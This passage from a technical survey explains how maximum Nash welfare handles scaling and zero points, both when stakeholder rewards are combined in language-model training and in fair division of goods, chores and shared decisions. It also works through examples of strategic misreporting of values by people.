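If the score is $\log(u_1 u_2)$, each response's probability is multiplied by $(u_1 u_2)^{1/\beta}$, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. Multiplying party 1's utilities by c changes every response's multiplier by the same factor, $c^{1/\beta}$, which cancels in the rescaling. If the score is instead the geometric mean, the multiplier is $e^{\sqrt{u_1 u_2}/\beta}$, and multiplying party 1's utilities by c has the same effect as dividing β by $\sqrt{c}$.

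For example, suppose response P has utilities (8, 0.5), response Q has utilities (1, 1), the reference model gives each response half the time, and β is 1.

| Score before the penalty | Chance of P | Chance of P after party 1 multiplies by 9 |
|---|---|---|
| geometric mean | 73% | 95% |
| sum of logarithms | 80% | 80% |

When party 1 inflates its rewards, the geometric mean of every response grows by the same factor, so party 1's interests gain no weight against party 2's. Inflating does weaken the penalty, but this helps party 1 only because party 1 gains from moving toward P. A party that prefers the reference model's behavior would want to deflate its rewards. The designer can remove both incentives by subtracting the penalty from the sum of logarithms. This also works if the designer averages each party's rewards over all prompts before taking logarithms, since rescaling then adds the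 same constant to every policy's score.

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a language model with the geometric mean of two scores and uses a KL coefficient of 0.001. If one score were 100 times larger, the geometric mean would be 10 times larger, which would have the same effect as lowering the coefficient to 0.0001. Normalizing the combined scores within each batch would cancel that factor. As in TriAlign, the developers fix the scoring rules in advance, so no stakeholder can choose the scale.

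### Results from recent systems

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on simulated conversations with personas from 75 social groups. They also trained a version without the Nash term for two of their tests: StereoSet, which measures social bias, and MMLU-Pro, which measures general knowledge.

| Test | Version | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
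| StereoSet | original model | 31.7% | 21.7% |
| StereoSet | without the Nash term | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| StereoSet | full method | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | original model | 76.7% | 71.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | without the Nash term | 78.6% | 71.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | full method | 80.5% | 80.0% |

The Nash term raised accuracy for the worst-off group by 16 percentage points on StereoSet and 9 on MMLU-Pro, and average accuracy rose too. The gains in equality were less consistent when prompts spelled out the style the user wanted. In that setting, TriAlign's gap between average and worst-off accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 7.4 points, against 2.1 for a rival training method, although TriAlign was more accurate both on average and for the worst-off group. Nguyen and colleagues did not try another objective that favors the worse-off, such as a power mean with a negative exponent, so it is unclear how much of the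 benefit is specific to Nash welfare.

In GTAlign, the two stakeholders are the user and the language model. Half of the user's score is for answer quality, and the rest is for a suitable length and short reasoning. The model's score, which Zhu and colleagues call its welfare, combines answer quality and length with scores for the format and quality of its reasoning. That reasoning includes a table of payoffs that the model writes before it answers. Each component has a defined zero, so the designers did not have to infer one from comparisons.

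Zhu and colleagues trained one version of a 3-billion-parameter model on the geometric mean of the two scores and others on either score alone or on an equally weighted sum. On four sets of tasks, the version trained on the geometric mean achieved the highest geometric mean, 7.2% above the best alternative on average, which is unsurprising because no other version was trained for that measure. The results for answer quality are more informative. The version trained on the geometric mean solved 49.8% of the math problems and scored 0.98 on a safety test, compared with 41.9% and 0.61 for the version trained on the sum.

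Three human raters also gave its answers an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a model trained only to imitate good answers. They did not rate the version trained on the sum, so we can't tell from their ratings whether training on the product was better than training on the sum.

Neither *TriAlign* nor *GTAlign* tested what happens when stakeholders exaggerate. They support Nash welfare for balancing goals that a developer can score, which is easier than combining the wishes of people who know how the system will use their answers. Explicit rules for combining people's feedback are still new, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the work on them as preprint-level and not yet settled practice.

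### Avoiding the zero with rankings

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) reject welfare functions, including Nash welfare, for learned rewards because adding a constant to someone's rewards can change the result. They instead use only each person's ranking of the possible policies, which doesn't depend on the scale or zero of the reward function.

Policies can choose actions at random, so there are infinitely many to rank. Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. These descriptions form a geometric body, and the share of policies in any part of it is that part's fraction of the total volume. A policy's rank for a person is the share of policies that the person likes no better than that one.

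One rule picks the policy whose lowest rank from any person is highest. Some policy provably ranks at or above at least 1/e of all policies, about 37%, for every person. To find the best policy under this rule, a program tries a rank, calculates how much reward each person needs to reach it, and checks whether a single policy can give everyone that much. It then raises or lowers the rank accordingly. Another rule, based on the Borda count used in elections, adds up each policy's ranks and picks the policy with the highest total.

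These rules discard less information than ordinary voting does. A ranking of all random policies shows which gambles a person would accept, so it contains all the information in a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the two ranking rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and their rewards had very different scales. The researchers rescaled everyone's results to run from 0 to 1, then computed the geometric mean. It was 0.05 when the inspector maximized the sum of the original rewards, 0.22 when it put the worst-off person first, and 0.54 under both ranking rules. They did not test a policy that maximized Nash welfare directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ranking rules do better than maximizing Nash welfare with a well-chosen zero.

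Using rankings removes the choice of zero, but the result then depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose there are two actions and two people, who each prefer a different one. The rule that maximizes the lowest rank gives each action a 50% chance. If the designer splits the second action into two near-copies, the policies form a triangle instead of a line, and the share of them that give the first action a chance below x becomes $1 - (1-x)^2$. The two people's ranks are now equal when this share is one half, so the first action's chance drops to 29%. A language model can phrase the same answer in countless ways, so the right list of actions is hard to determine. The computation would also be far larger than in the warehouse test, which had 243 situations and six actions.

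Zhong and colleagues offer another method that needs no zero. For each pair of responses, it averages the parties' margins of preference, meaning the share of choices for one response minus the share for the other. It then looks for a randomized policy that no other policy beats on average. A party can still gain by exaggerating. In the example with A and B, party 1 prefers A by 64 percentage points and party 2 prefers B by 46, so A wins. If party 2's labelers always pick B, their margin rises to 100 and B wins. If party 1's labelers then always pick A, A and B tie.

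### Testing a training system

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a reward model with desirable aggregation properties does not necessarily produce a policy with those properties, so a designer needs to check the policy as well as the reward functions. The designer can run the following tests, beginning with the easiest.

1. Multiply one party's learned rewards by 10, and then by 1/10, while leaving every constant, floor and penalty as it is in the real system. Score a fixed set of policies each time and check that their ranking stays the same. Repeat this for every party.
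2. Simulate a party that exaggerates. Generate new choices for it with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model gives for doubled rewards, so that an 82% preference becomes 95%. Fit the rewards again and see whether the selected policy moves in that party's favor. This also tests the effect of any bounds on the rewards.
3. Add a constant to all of one party's rewards. If the zero is a named response, nothing should change. If the zero is a fixed number, find the range of constants over which the same policy wins. A designer who has set $C_0$ at 1.9 in the first example with A and B should know that the answer changes at 2.
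4. Train the model with the original rewards and again with one party's rewards rescaled, using several random seeds for each. Measure every party's average reward in the original units. The two sets of runs should differ no more than runs with identical rewards differ from one another.

The last test takes a lot of computation, but it is worth running because training can go wrong in ways that are not visible in the formula. Lu and Jiang compared nine existing methods for training a model on accuracy, conciseness and clarity at once. On one small model, eight of the nine methods improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy. On another model, trained with the same procedure, only one method did. A designer who switches to a different base model should therefore repeat the retraining test.

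## What maximum Nash welfare guarantees in fair division

The maximum Nash welfare (MNW) rule picks an allocation with the largest product of utilities. Its best-known guarantees concern people who divide goods, such as the heirs to a house full of furniture. They hold when people report their values honestly, utilities are additive (a bundle is worth the sum of its goods' separate values), and an empty bundle counts as zero. These guarantees can fail with a different zero. If the designer measures gains relative to a uniform lottery, for example, one person may envy another's chances.

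### Divisible goods as a market with equal budgets

Suppose two people divide some land and some timber, and each can receive any fraction of either. Person 1 values all the land at 8 and all the timber at 2, while person 2 values them at 6 and 4. If $v_{ij}$ is person i's value for the whole of good j and $x_{ij}$ is the fraction they receive, the designer can find the largest product by solving a program that Eisenberg and Gale published in 1959:

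$$\max \sum_i \ln\Big(\sum_j v_{ij}x_{ij}\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{ for every good } j$$

Software can solve this quickly even for many people and goods. In the example, person 1 gets five sixths of the land, and person 2 gets the rest of the land and all the timber.

| | All the land | All the timber | Person 1's bundle | Person 2's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
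| Value to person 1 | 8 | 2 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Value to person 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Price | $1.20 | $0.80 | $1 | $1 |

The prices follow from the program. Giving person i a little more of good j raises the logarithm of their utility $u_i$ at the rate $v_{ij}/u_i$. At the optimum, everyone who receives part of a good has the same rate for it, and nobody else has a higher one. Otherwise the designer could raise the total by moving some of that good to someone else. If we treat this common rate as the good's price $p_j$, person i spends

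$$\sum_j p_j x_{ij} = \sum_j \frac{v_{ij}}{u_i}\, x_{ij} = \frac{u_i}{u_i} = 1$$

Everyone therefore spends exactly one dollar, and no one could get more utility for it at these prices. Since $v_{ij}/u_i$ never exceeds $p_j$, no good yields person i more than $u_i$ utility per dollar, and the goods they receive yield exactly that much.

In a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, everyone has the same budget and buys their favorite affordable bundle, and all the goods are sold. Hal Varian proposed it in 1974 as a way to divide goods fairly and efficiently. As Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, its allocations of divisible goods are exactly those with the largest product of utilities.

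Nobody envies anyone else in such a market, because everyone could have afforded any other person's bundle. The allocation is also proportional, meaning that each of the n people gets at least 1/n of what they think all the goods are worth. This is because the n bundles together contain all the goods, and each person values their own bundle at least as highly as any other.

The market also shows why inflating all of one's reported values by the same factor gains nothing. Someone who multiplies them by 100 claims 100 times as much value per dollar from every good, but still has only one dollar to spend.

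### Indivisible goods and envy up to one good

When two people both want the only painting, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other. Researchers therefore often settle for envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which allows envy only if removing some single good from the envied bundle would eliminate it.

EF1 is easy to achieve on its own. If people take turns picking their favorite remaining good, each person likes each good they pick at least as much as anything the others pick before that person's next turn. Envy can come only from goods that others picked before the person's first turn, and each of them picked at most one. But the resulting allocation isn't always Pareto optimal, because two people may both gain by trading one good for several.

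Maximizing the sum or the minimum of utilities doesn't guarantee EF1. Maximizing either objective among only the EF1 allocations may produce a result that is not Pareto optimal. Caragiannis and colleagues first hoped to divide the goods as if they were divisible and then give each good to someone who had received part of it, but they found a case in which every such assignment violates EF1.

They then proved that every MNW allocation is both EF1 and Pareto optimal. For EF1, suppose that person i envies person j no matter which one good we remove from j's bundle. Among the goods in that bundle that i values, we choose the good g with the lowest ratio of j's value to i's value. Transferring g from j to i would raise the product, so the allocation can't have had the largest product.

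Let $A_i$ and $A_j$ be the two bundles. Because g has the lowest ratio, it makes up no larger a fraction of the bundle's value for j than for i. And because i would still envy j if g were gone, $v_i(A_j)$ is larger than $v_i(A_i) + v_i(g)$. Together these give

$$\frac{v_j(g)}{v_j(A_j)} \;\le\; \frac{v_i(g)}{v_i(A_j)} \;<\; \frac{v_i(g)}{v_i(A_i)+v_i(g)}$$

The left side is the fraction of j's utility that j would lose. The right side is the fraction of i's new utility that would come from g. If j lost exactly that fraction, the product would not change. Since j loses less, the product rises.

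Suppose i's bundle is worth 3 to i, and j has three goods worth 4, 3 and 2 to i and 5, 3 and 4 to j. Removing the good i values most still leaves j with goods worth 5 to i, so the allocation isn't EF1. The second good has the lowest ratio of j's value to i's, 3/3. Moving it to i raises i's utility from 3 to 6 and lowers j's from 12 to 9, so the product rises from 36 to 54. If j had multiplied every reported value by 100, all three ratios would be 100 times larger and the second good would still have the lowest one.

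The proof assumes that everyone can get something they value. If that is impossible, the theorem still holds under the usual tie-break, which first gives positive utility to as many people as possible.

EF1 permits some allocations that look unfair. In *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations*, Plaut and Roughgarden (2017) consider three goods worth 5, 3 and 1 to person 1 and 5, 1 and 3 to person 2. Suppose person 1 gets the first good. MNW then gives person 1 the second good as well, for a product of 8 × 3 = 24. Person 2 gets only the third good, which they value at 3, and envies person 1's bundle, which they value at 6. The envy disappears only if we remove the first good, the more valuable one in that bundle.

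Giving person 2 the last two goods yields a smaller product, 5 × 4 = 20, but satisfies a stricter condition, envy-freeness up to any good (EFX). Under EFX, removing any good from the envied bundle, even the least valuable, must end the envy. For two people who both place some value on every good, Plaut and Roughgarden show that the designer can achieve both EFX and Pareto optimality by rescaling each person's values to the same total, maximizing the smaller utility, and breaking ties by the larger one.

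### Maximin shares and the use on Spliddit

Another test of fairness asks what a person could secure by dividing the goods into n bundles and then receiving the one they like least. This is their maximin share. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that MNW gives everyone at least the following fraction of it:

$$\frac{2}{1+\sqrt{4n-3}}$$

The fraction is about 62% for two people, 50% for three and 28% for ten. No larger fraction holds in every case, and an example adapted from the proof suggests this for three people. Person 1 values five goods at 10, 19, 19, 4 and 4. Persons 2 and 3 want different goods. Each wants only one of the goods that Person 1 values at 19, which they value at 2, and one of those that Person 1 values at 4, which they value at 1.

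MNW gives person 1 only the good worth 10, for a product of 10 × 3 × 3 = 90. Moving one of the 19s from person 2 to person 1 would lower the product to 29 × 1 × 3 = 87. But person 1 could have divided the goods into bundles worth 18, 19 and 19, so their maximin share is 18 and they get 56% of it. Raising the 19s toward 20 and the 4s toward 5 brings this fraction as close to 50% as we like.

MNW has done much better on real cases. Caragiannis and colleagues applied it to 1,281 divisions that people had set up on Spliddit, a nonprofit website for fair division. Everyone got their full maximin share in more than 95% of these cases, and nobody got less than three quarters of it.

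Spliddit asks each user to divide 1,000 points among the goods. Its original method looked for an envy-free allocation, then a proportional one if none existed, and failing that, one that gave everyone their maximin share. Among the allocations that met the strictest achievable standard, it chose one with the highest total value. In January 2016, a user dividing an inheritance with three brothers tried the demonstration with three people and five equally valuable goods. The site gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others. This met the maximin standard because, however five goods are split into three bundles, at least one bundle has no more than one good. MNW gives two people two goods each and the third person one, and Spliddit switched to it that May.

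The 1,000-point limit would stop users from inflating their values under any objective. MNW doesn't need the limit for that, but whole-number values up to 1,000 make an MNW allocation easier to compute. Finding one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This is true even for two people with identical values. The product of their values is largest when the total is split as evenly as possible, and it is hard even to tell whether an exactly even split exists.

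Caragiannis and colleagues replaced the logarithm with straight lines that agree with it at every whole number. Their program handled random cases with 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds. It took about 15 seconds on a case as large as the biggest they had heard of, in which ten siblings had inherited roughly 1,400 items.

Faster methods that only come close to the largest product don't keep the guarantees. If two people divide ten identical goods six to four, the product is 96% of the maximum, but the person with four would envy the other even if we removed one of the six. On Spliddit's scale, any allocation that fails EF1 or Pareto optimality falls short of the best sum of logarithms by at least about one millionth. A designer who uses the same scale can keep both properties by setting the solver's error below that gap.

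### Why only the product works

*On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (Eckart, Psomas and Verma, 2024) shows how much the choice of objective matters. In its example, two people divide ten goods. Person 1 values each good at 1, and person 2 values each at one billion. EF1 requires that each person get five goods. The table also includes the exponents 0.1 and −0.1 to show that an exponent close to zero isn't enough for EF1.

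| Exponent p | Goods for person 1 | Goods for person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0 (Nash) | 5 | 5 |
| −0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 9 | 1 |

The power means are welfarist rules. A welfarist rule scores each allocation using only the utility each person gets from it, and picks one with the highest score. The score doesn't depend on which goods produced those utilities or what else people could have had. An additive welfarist rule applies some increasing function f to each person's utility and adds up the results. MNW is the additive rule in which f is the logarithm.

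Suksompong (2022) proved in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* that no additive welfarist rule other than maximum Nash welfare guarantees EF1, even for two people. The simplest case in the proof has three goods. Person 1 values the first two at y each and the third at zero. Person 2 values the first two at z each and the third at slightly less than z.

The rule must give the third good to person 2, since only person 2 wants it. EF1 then requires each person to get one of the other two goods. If person 1 got neither, they would envy person 2 by more than one good, and if person 1 got both, person 2 would envy them by more than one good. So raising person 1's utility from y to 2y while lowering person 2's from almost 2z to almost z must not increase the score. Since y and z can be any positive numbers, and either can be the larger, doubling a person's utility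 must add the same amount to the score whatever that utility was before.

The square root fails this test. It adds about 4.1 when utility doubles from 100 to 200 but only 0.4 when it doubles from 1 to 2, so someone who values the goods at 100 each can get both. Similar cases with five goods, seven goods and so on show that going from two goods to three, or three to four, must also add an amount that doesn't depend on the value of each good. Suksompong showed that only the logarithm meets all these conditions, apart from changes that don't affect the choice, such as multiplying it by a positive constant.

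In *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Yuen and Suksompong (2023) removed the requirement that the rule's score be a sum. They assume only that the score is continuous and increases when anyone's positive utility does. If such a rule always gives an EF1 allocation when it is possible for everyone to get positive utility, its score must be an increasing function of the product of utilities.

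*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) shows that two natural ways of weakening EF1 give a designer no more choice of welfarist rule. One allows envy that disappears after removing some fixed number k of goods. The other, proportionality up to k goods, requires only that each person would reach 1/n of their total value if they received k more goods. However large k is, MNW is the only welfarist rule that guarantees either one, even if each person values all the goods equally.

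When there are enough goods, allowing a shortfall of k goods hardly matters. If two people divide 1,000 identical goods, proportionality up to ten goods requires each to get at least 490. But if person 1 values each good at 1 and person 2 values each at one billion, maximizing the sum of utilities raised to the power 0.1 gives person 1 only about 91 goods. To meet the requirement, a rule must divide identical goods almost equally whatever each person says a good is worth. Celine and colleagues show that the rule's score must then stay the same when one person's utility is multiplied by any factor and another's is divided by it, which is true only of scores based on the product of utilities.

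In these theorems, scale invariance follows from requiring EF1 rather than being assumed, because EF1 compares each person's bundle with the others' on that person's own scale. When everyone's values already share a scale, EF1 can be easier to guarantee. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024) show in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* that if each person values all the goods equally and everyone's values add up to the same total, any additive rule with diminishing returns to utility guarantees EF1.

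When three or more people have equal total values and the goods can differ in value, MNW is again the only additive welfarist rule that always gives EF1. But if all values are whole numbers, as on Spliddit, a rule based on harmonic numbers also guarantees EF1. It scores a utility of u as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/u and adds up the scores.

The harmonic rule avoids one drawback of MNW. The same paper gives an example that works for any group of four or more people. With ten people and ten goods, only one allocation gives everyone something, so MNW must choose it. One person gets a utility of 10 and the others get 1 each, for a total of 19. The harmonic rule instead leaves one person with nothing, gives seven people 9 each and gives two people 10 each, for a total of 83. That allocation is also EF1 and Pareto optimal.

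The characterizations are also limited to welfarist rules. Suksompong notes that other procedures guarantee both EF1 and Pareto optimality, and that one of them has a better running-time guarantee than MNW. A designer can therefore get both properties without maximizing the product of people's utilities, but not by maximizing another function of them.

### Normalizing values first

Eckart, Psomas and Verma go outside the welfarist family by dividing each person's utility by that person's value for all the goods together. They then apply a power mean to the resulting fractions. Multiplying someone's values by a constant does not change their fraction, so every normalized power mean is scale-invariant. In the ten-goods example, both people now value each good at a tenth of the total, and any exponent below 1 gives each person five goods.

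For divisible goods, maximizing a normalized power mean with p at or below zero always gives a proportional and Pareto optimal allocation. The optimum again looks like a market, but each person's budget is proportional to their fraction raised to the power p. At p = 0 the budgets are equal. At p = −1, someone whose fraction is half another person's has twice the budget, so people with smaller budgets may envy them. Proportionality can fail for every p above zero.

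For indivisible goods and two people, every exponent at or below zero gives EF1 and Pareto optimality. With three or more people, negative exponents don't guarantee even proportionality up to one good. In one example, three people divide seven goods, which Person 1 values equally. Person 2 places almost all their value on the last good and, say, 1% on the other six together. Person 3 wants only the last good and must get it, or the objective would be zero.

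With p = −1, person 2 gets five of the remaining six goods, because their fraction is tiny and the objective gives heavy weight to raising small fractions. Person 1 gets one good, or a seventh of the total value, and even a second good would leave them short of a third. MNW gives persons 1 and 2 three goods each. Person 2 gains under the negative exponent by valuing a good that goes to someone else anyway.

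The designer can fix this by first allocating the goods as if they were divisible and then using a market-based method to round the result to whole goods. Eckart and colleagues show that the resulting allocation is proportional up to one good and Pareto optimal for any number of people and any p at or below zero.

### Chores

The product doesn't help with dividing chores. Minimizing the product of people's disutilities would give all the chores to one person, since everyone else's disutility would be zero. No other welfarist rule works either, because an envy-free rule must always give two people equal shares of a single job that they can split in any proportion.

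| Cost of the whole job (person 1, person 2) | Costs of an equal split | Costs if one person does it all |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | (1, 4) | (2, 0) |
| 8, 2 | (4, 1) | (0, 2) |

In the first case, the rule must rank costs of (1, 4) above (2, 0). Since (2, 0) is better for both people than (4, 1), the rule must also rank (1, 4) above (4, 1). In the second case, the rule must rank (4, 1) above (0, 2). Since (0, 2) is better for both people than (1, 4), the rule must also rank (4, 1) above (1, 4), which contradicts the first case. If the numbers were benefits instead of costs, there would be no conflict, because both equal splits would have a product of 4 and the other splits would have a product of zero.

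Eckart and colleagues prove the stronger result that no welfarist rule for chores can ensure that each person's cost stays within any fixed multiple of what another person's bundle would cost them. For indivisible chores, this holds even if a fixed number of them may be removed.

Normalizing helps here too, although less than with goods. If the chores are divisible and the designer minimizes a normalized power mean of costs with p at or above 1, each person's cost is at most $n^{1/p}$ times their proportional share. For two people and p = 10, that is at most about 7% above the proportional share. For indivisible chores and two people, any p at or above 2 gives EF1, which for chores means that any envy would disappear if the envious person dropped one of their own chores. With three or more people, exponents below n can fail to give EF1.

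*Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (Mahara, 2025) settled a long-open question by proving that an EF1 and Pareto optimal allocation of indivisible chores always exists when costs are additive. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to choose weights for a weighted sum of costs, and a separate procedure then selects a suitable allocation from those that minimize the sum. The weights differ from case to case, so the method isn't welfarist. When the number of people is fixed, an algorithm can find an EF1 and Pareto optimal allocation in a reasonable time.

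EF1 and Pareto optimality compare each person's costs only with that person's other costs. If someone doubles all their reported costs, the same allocations still satisfy both conditions, so the designer can divide chores without letting scale matter. But when several allocations qualify, the designer needs another way to choose among them, because no product of utilities ranks them.

A stronger guarantee, envy-freeness up to any chore, is not always possible. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) gives examples, for every group size of four or more, in which no allocation satisfies it, even with only three kinds of chores and two kinds of people.

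The guarantees also depend on additivity. *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (2026) contains an example with two people in which no allocation is both EF1 and Pareto optimal, whether the items are goods or chores. The items overlap, and the overlapping part counts only once in a bundle, as when someone receives two guidebooks to the same city.

### Decisions that everyone shares

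When a town sets a speed limit, or a developer trains one language model for several groups, everyone gets the same outcome rather than a share of some goods. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) gives the example of Alice, who likes Italian food, and Bob, who likes Indian food, choosing a restaurant together. Alice can't envy Bob, because they eat at the same restaurant and swapping places wouldn't change that. EF1 therefore gives a designer no guarantee about a shared policy.

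Proportionality still makes sense if the group makes several decisions. Each person's share is 1/n of the utility they would get if they alone decided everything. If Alice and Bob also choose a film and care equally about both decisions, each can get their share by deciding one of them. MNW is Pareto optimal in this setting and guarantees proportionality up to one issue, meaning each person would reach their share if they could change one decision in their favor.

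Every outcome meets this guarantee when there are no more decisions than people. Each person's most important decision then accounts for at least 1/n of the most utility they could get, so changing that decision in their favor would always be enough to give them a 1/n share. When there is only one decision, such as which restaurant to choose, the problem reduces to ordinary bargaining.

Conitzer and colleagues also consider what a person could secure if people took turns deciding one issue each and that person always went last. When people divide goods, MNW guarantees more than half of this amount. For shared decisions, MNW guarantees only 1/n of this amount, and the true guarantee can't be much better for large groups. *On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Public Goods* (Garg, Kulkarni and Murhekar, 2021) shows that the same guarantees hold when a group may choose only a limited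 number of projects from a list.

Guarantees for individuals can also fail to protect large groups. Suppose 100 residents must choose ten projects. Nine residents each want one project that nobody else wants, and the other 91 all want the same ten parks. Each funded project is worth 1 to everyone who wants it. To avoid a product of zero, MNW must fund all nine individual projects, which leaves room for only one park. Each of the 91 gets a utility of 1, which still exceeds their proportional share of 0.1, a hundredth of the value of all ten parks.

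*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) uses a stronger condition called the core to protect such groups. A group can object if some other outcome would be better for its members even after their utility from it is multiplied by the group's share of the population. In the example, the 91 could object because 91% of ten parks is 9.1, more than the one they get.

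If the residents could fund parts of projects, the problem would disappear. Maximizing the product would then put 91% of the funding into parks and 1% into each individual project. Fain and colleagues show that the Nash optimum is always in the core when outcomes are divisible. When projects can't be split, there may be no outcome in the core.

Fain and colleagues therefore add a constant to everyone's utility before multiplying, so that one person's zero no longer makes the whole product zero. In the example, a constant of 1 is enough to make all ten parks the best choice, although the nine other residents then get nothing. When the group must choose a fixed number of projects, some outcome always comes close to the core: no group would still object if each member received, on top of what they already get, twice the value of their favorite project. Before adding the constant, Fain and colleagues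 rescale each person's utilities so that their favorite project is worth 1, so nobody can make the constant matter less by inflating their numbers.

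## Misreports of relative value that still pay

When a designer divides goods by maximizing Nash welfare and sets everyone's utility for an empty bundle to zero, people can't gain by rescaling their reports, and they can't shift their zero point. They can still lie about how much one good is worth to them compared with another, and they often benefit from doing so.

### Hiding interest in what one will get anyway

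Suppose two people share two divisible items. Each must report values that add up to 1, which leaves them no choice of scale. Person 1 truly values the items at 0.8 and 0.2, and person 2 values them at 0.2 and 0.8. If both report honestly, each gets all of their favorite item, worth 0.8 to them.

Now person 1 reports 0.3 and 0.7. Person 1 still gets all of item 1, because the reported ratio of 3 to 7 puts more relative weight on it than person 2's ratio of 1 to 4. But person 1 also gets a fraction x of item 2, which the rule chooses to maximize

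$$(0.3 + 0.7x)\cdot 0.8(1 - x)$$

The maximum is at x = 2/7. Person 1's true utility is now 0.8 + 0.2 × 2/7, or about 0.857. Person 2 keeps five sevenths of item 2, so their true utility drops from 0.8 to about 0.571.

Nash welfare depends on proportional changes in utility, and the lie makes person 1 look badly off. Item 1 alone seems to give them a utility of only 0.3, so the first 1% of item 2 appears to raise their utility by 2.3% while lowering person 2's by only 1%. In the equivalent market, where each person has a dollar, the price of item 1 falls from $1 to $0.60 because the only person who cares much about it pretends not to. Person 1 buys it and spends the remaining 40 cents on item 2, which now costs $1.40.

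A person can gain by understating their interest in whatever they will get anyway and overstating their interest in what others want. The table shows how far person 1 can take this strategy while person 2 reports honestly.

| Person 1's report | Share of item 1 | Share of item 2 | Person 1's true utility | Person 2's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 (honest) | 100% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
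| 0.5, 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 100% | 17% | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 100% | 29% | 0.857 | 0.571 |
| 0.21, 0.79 | 100% | 37% | 0.873 | 0.506 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0% | 63% | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Person 1 gains nothing by understating the value of item 1 only slightly. But if their reported value for it drops below 0.2, person 2 appears to want the item relatively more and gets it. Person 1 therefore needs a fair idea of what person 2 will report. If person 2's values were 0.35 and 0.65, reporting 0.3 and 0.7 would leave person 1 with 0.154, instead of the 0.8 they would get by reporting honestly.

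In an example from Brânzei and colleagues, the same trick works with an item that nobody else wants. Person 1 wants only item 1, while person 2 values both items at 0.5. If both report honestly, person 1 gets item 1 and person 2 gets item 2. If person 2 instead reports a value of 0.01 for item 2, they still get all of it, plus 49% of item 1, and their true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.745. A smaller positive number would do slightly better, but zero would not, because the rule discards items that nobody claims to value.

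### Lies that keep the order of preference

In the first example, person 1 claimed to prefer the item they liked less. A designer who already knew everyone's rankings could reject that report. But Aziz and Brown prove that people can gain by lying even if everyone reports their true order of preference and each person has only two levels of value.

The proof uses five people and five divisible items. Person 1 values item 1 at 10 and the others at 1 each. Person 2 values item 3 at 10 and the others at 6 each, and person 3 values items 2 and 4 at 10 each and the others at 4 each. Persons 4 and 5 want only item 5, which they split. If everyone is honest, person 1 gets item 1, person 2 gets item 3 plus a total of one sixth of an item from items 2 and 4, and person 3 gets the rest of items 2 and 4.

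Person 1 then claims that the four lesser items are worth 8 each instead of 1. Item 1 is still their favorite, and they are still indifferent among the others.

| | True utility if all are honest | True utility after person 1 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 10.375 |
| Person 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Person 3 | 18.33 | 16.25 |
| Persons 4 and 5 | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

Person 1 gains three eighths of an item from items 2 and 4. That gain is worth less than 4% of person 1's utility, while person 2 loses about 9% and person 3 about 11%.

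Aziz and Brown remark that agents can manipulate the rule in this way even though they can't do so by scaling their utilities. The lie works because it changes the ratio between the two values from 10:1 to 10:8. It also works for indivisible goods, however the designer breaks ties, since one can replace each item with many small identical goods.

### Claiming to be less cautious

Even with a single good, people can misreport relative value by lying about how much part of the good is worth compared with all of it. Suppose two people split one unit and get nothing if they fail to agree. Person 2's utility equals their share. Person 1 is more cautious about risk, and their utility is the square root of their share, $x$. If both are honest, the designer maximizes $\sqrt{x}\,(1-x)$, and person 1 gets one third. If person 1 claims that their utility also equals their share, the designer maximizes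 $x(1-x)$, and person 1 gets half. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) gives a version of this example with two goods.

The false claim changes the curvature of person 1's utility function, which is different from its scale.

| Person 1's utility for | Nothing | A quarter | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| true utility (square root) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| true utility multiplied by 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
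| false claim (equal to the share) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the utility of a quarter of the good is halfway between the utility of nothing and that of the whole unit. Person 1 would therefore accept a quarter for certain in place of a coin toss for the whole unit, while someone with the utilities in the last row would need half. Curvature describes how a person chooses under risk, whereas scale affects none of their choices, so scale invariance does not protect against lies about curvature.

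Nash welfare gives less to cautious people because extra amounts raise their utility by a smaller proportion. At an equal split, increasing person 1's share by 1% raises their true utility by only about 0.5% but lowers person 2's by 1%. If the two report utilities of $x^a$ and $(1-x)^b$, with neither exponent above 1, person 1's share is a/(a + b). Person 1 therefore gains by reporting a higher a, whatever b is.

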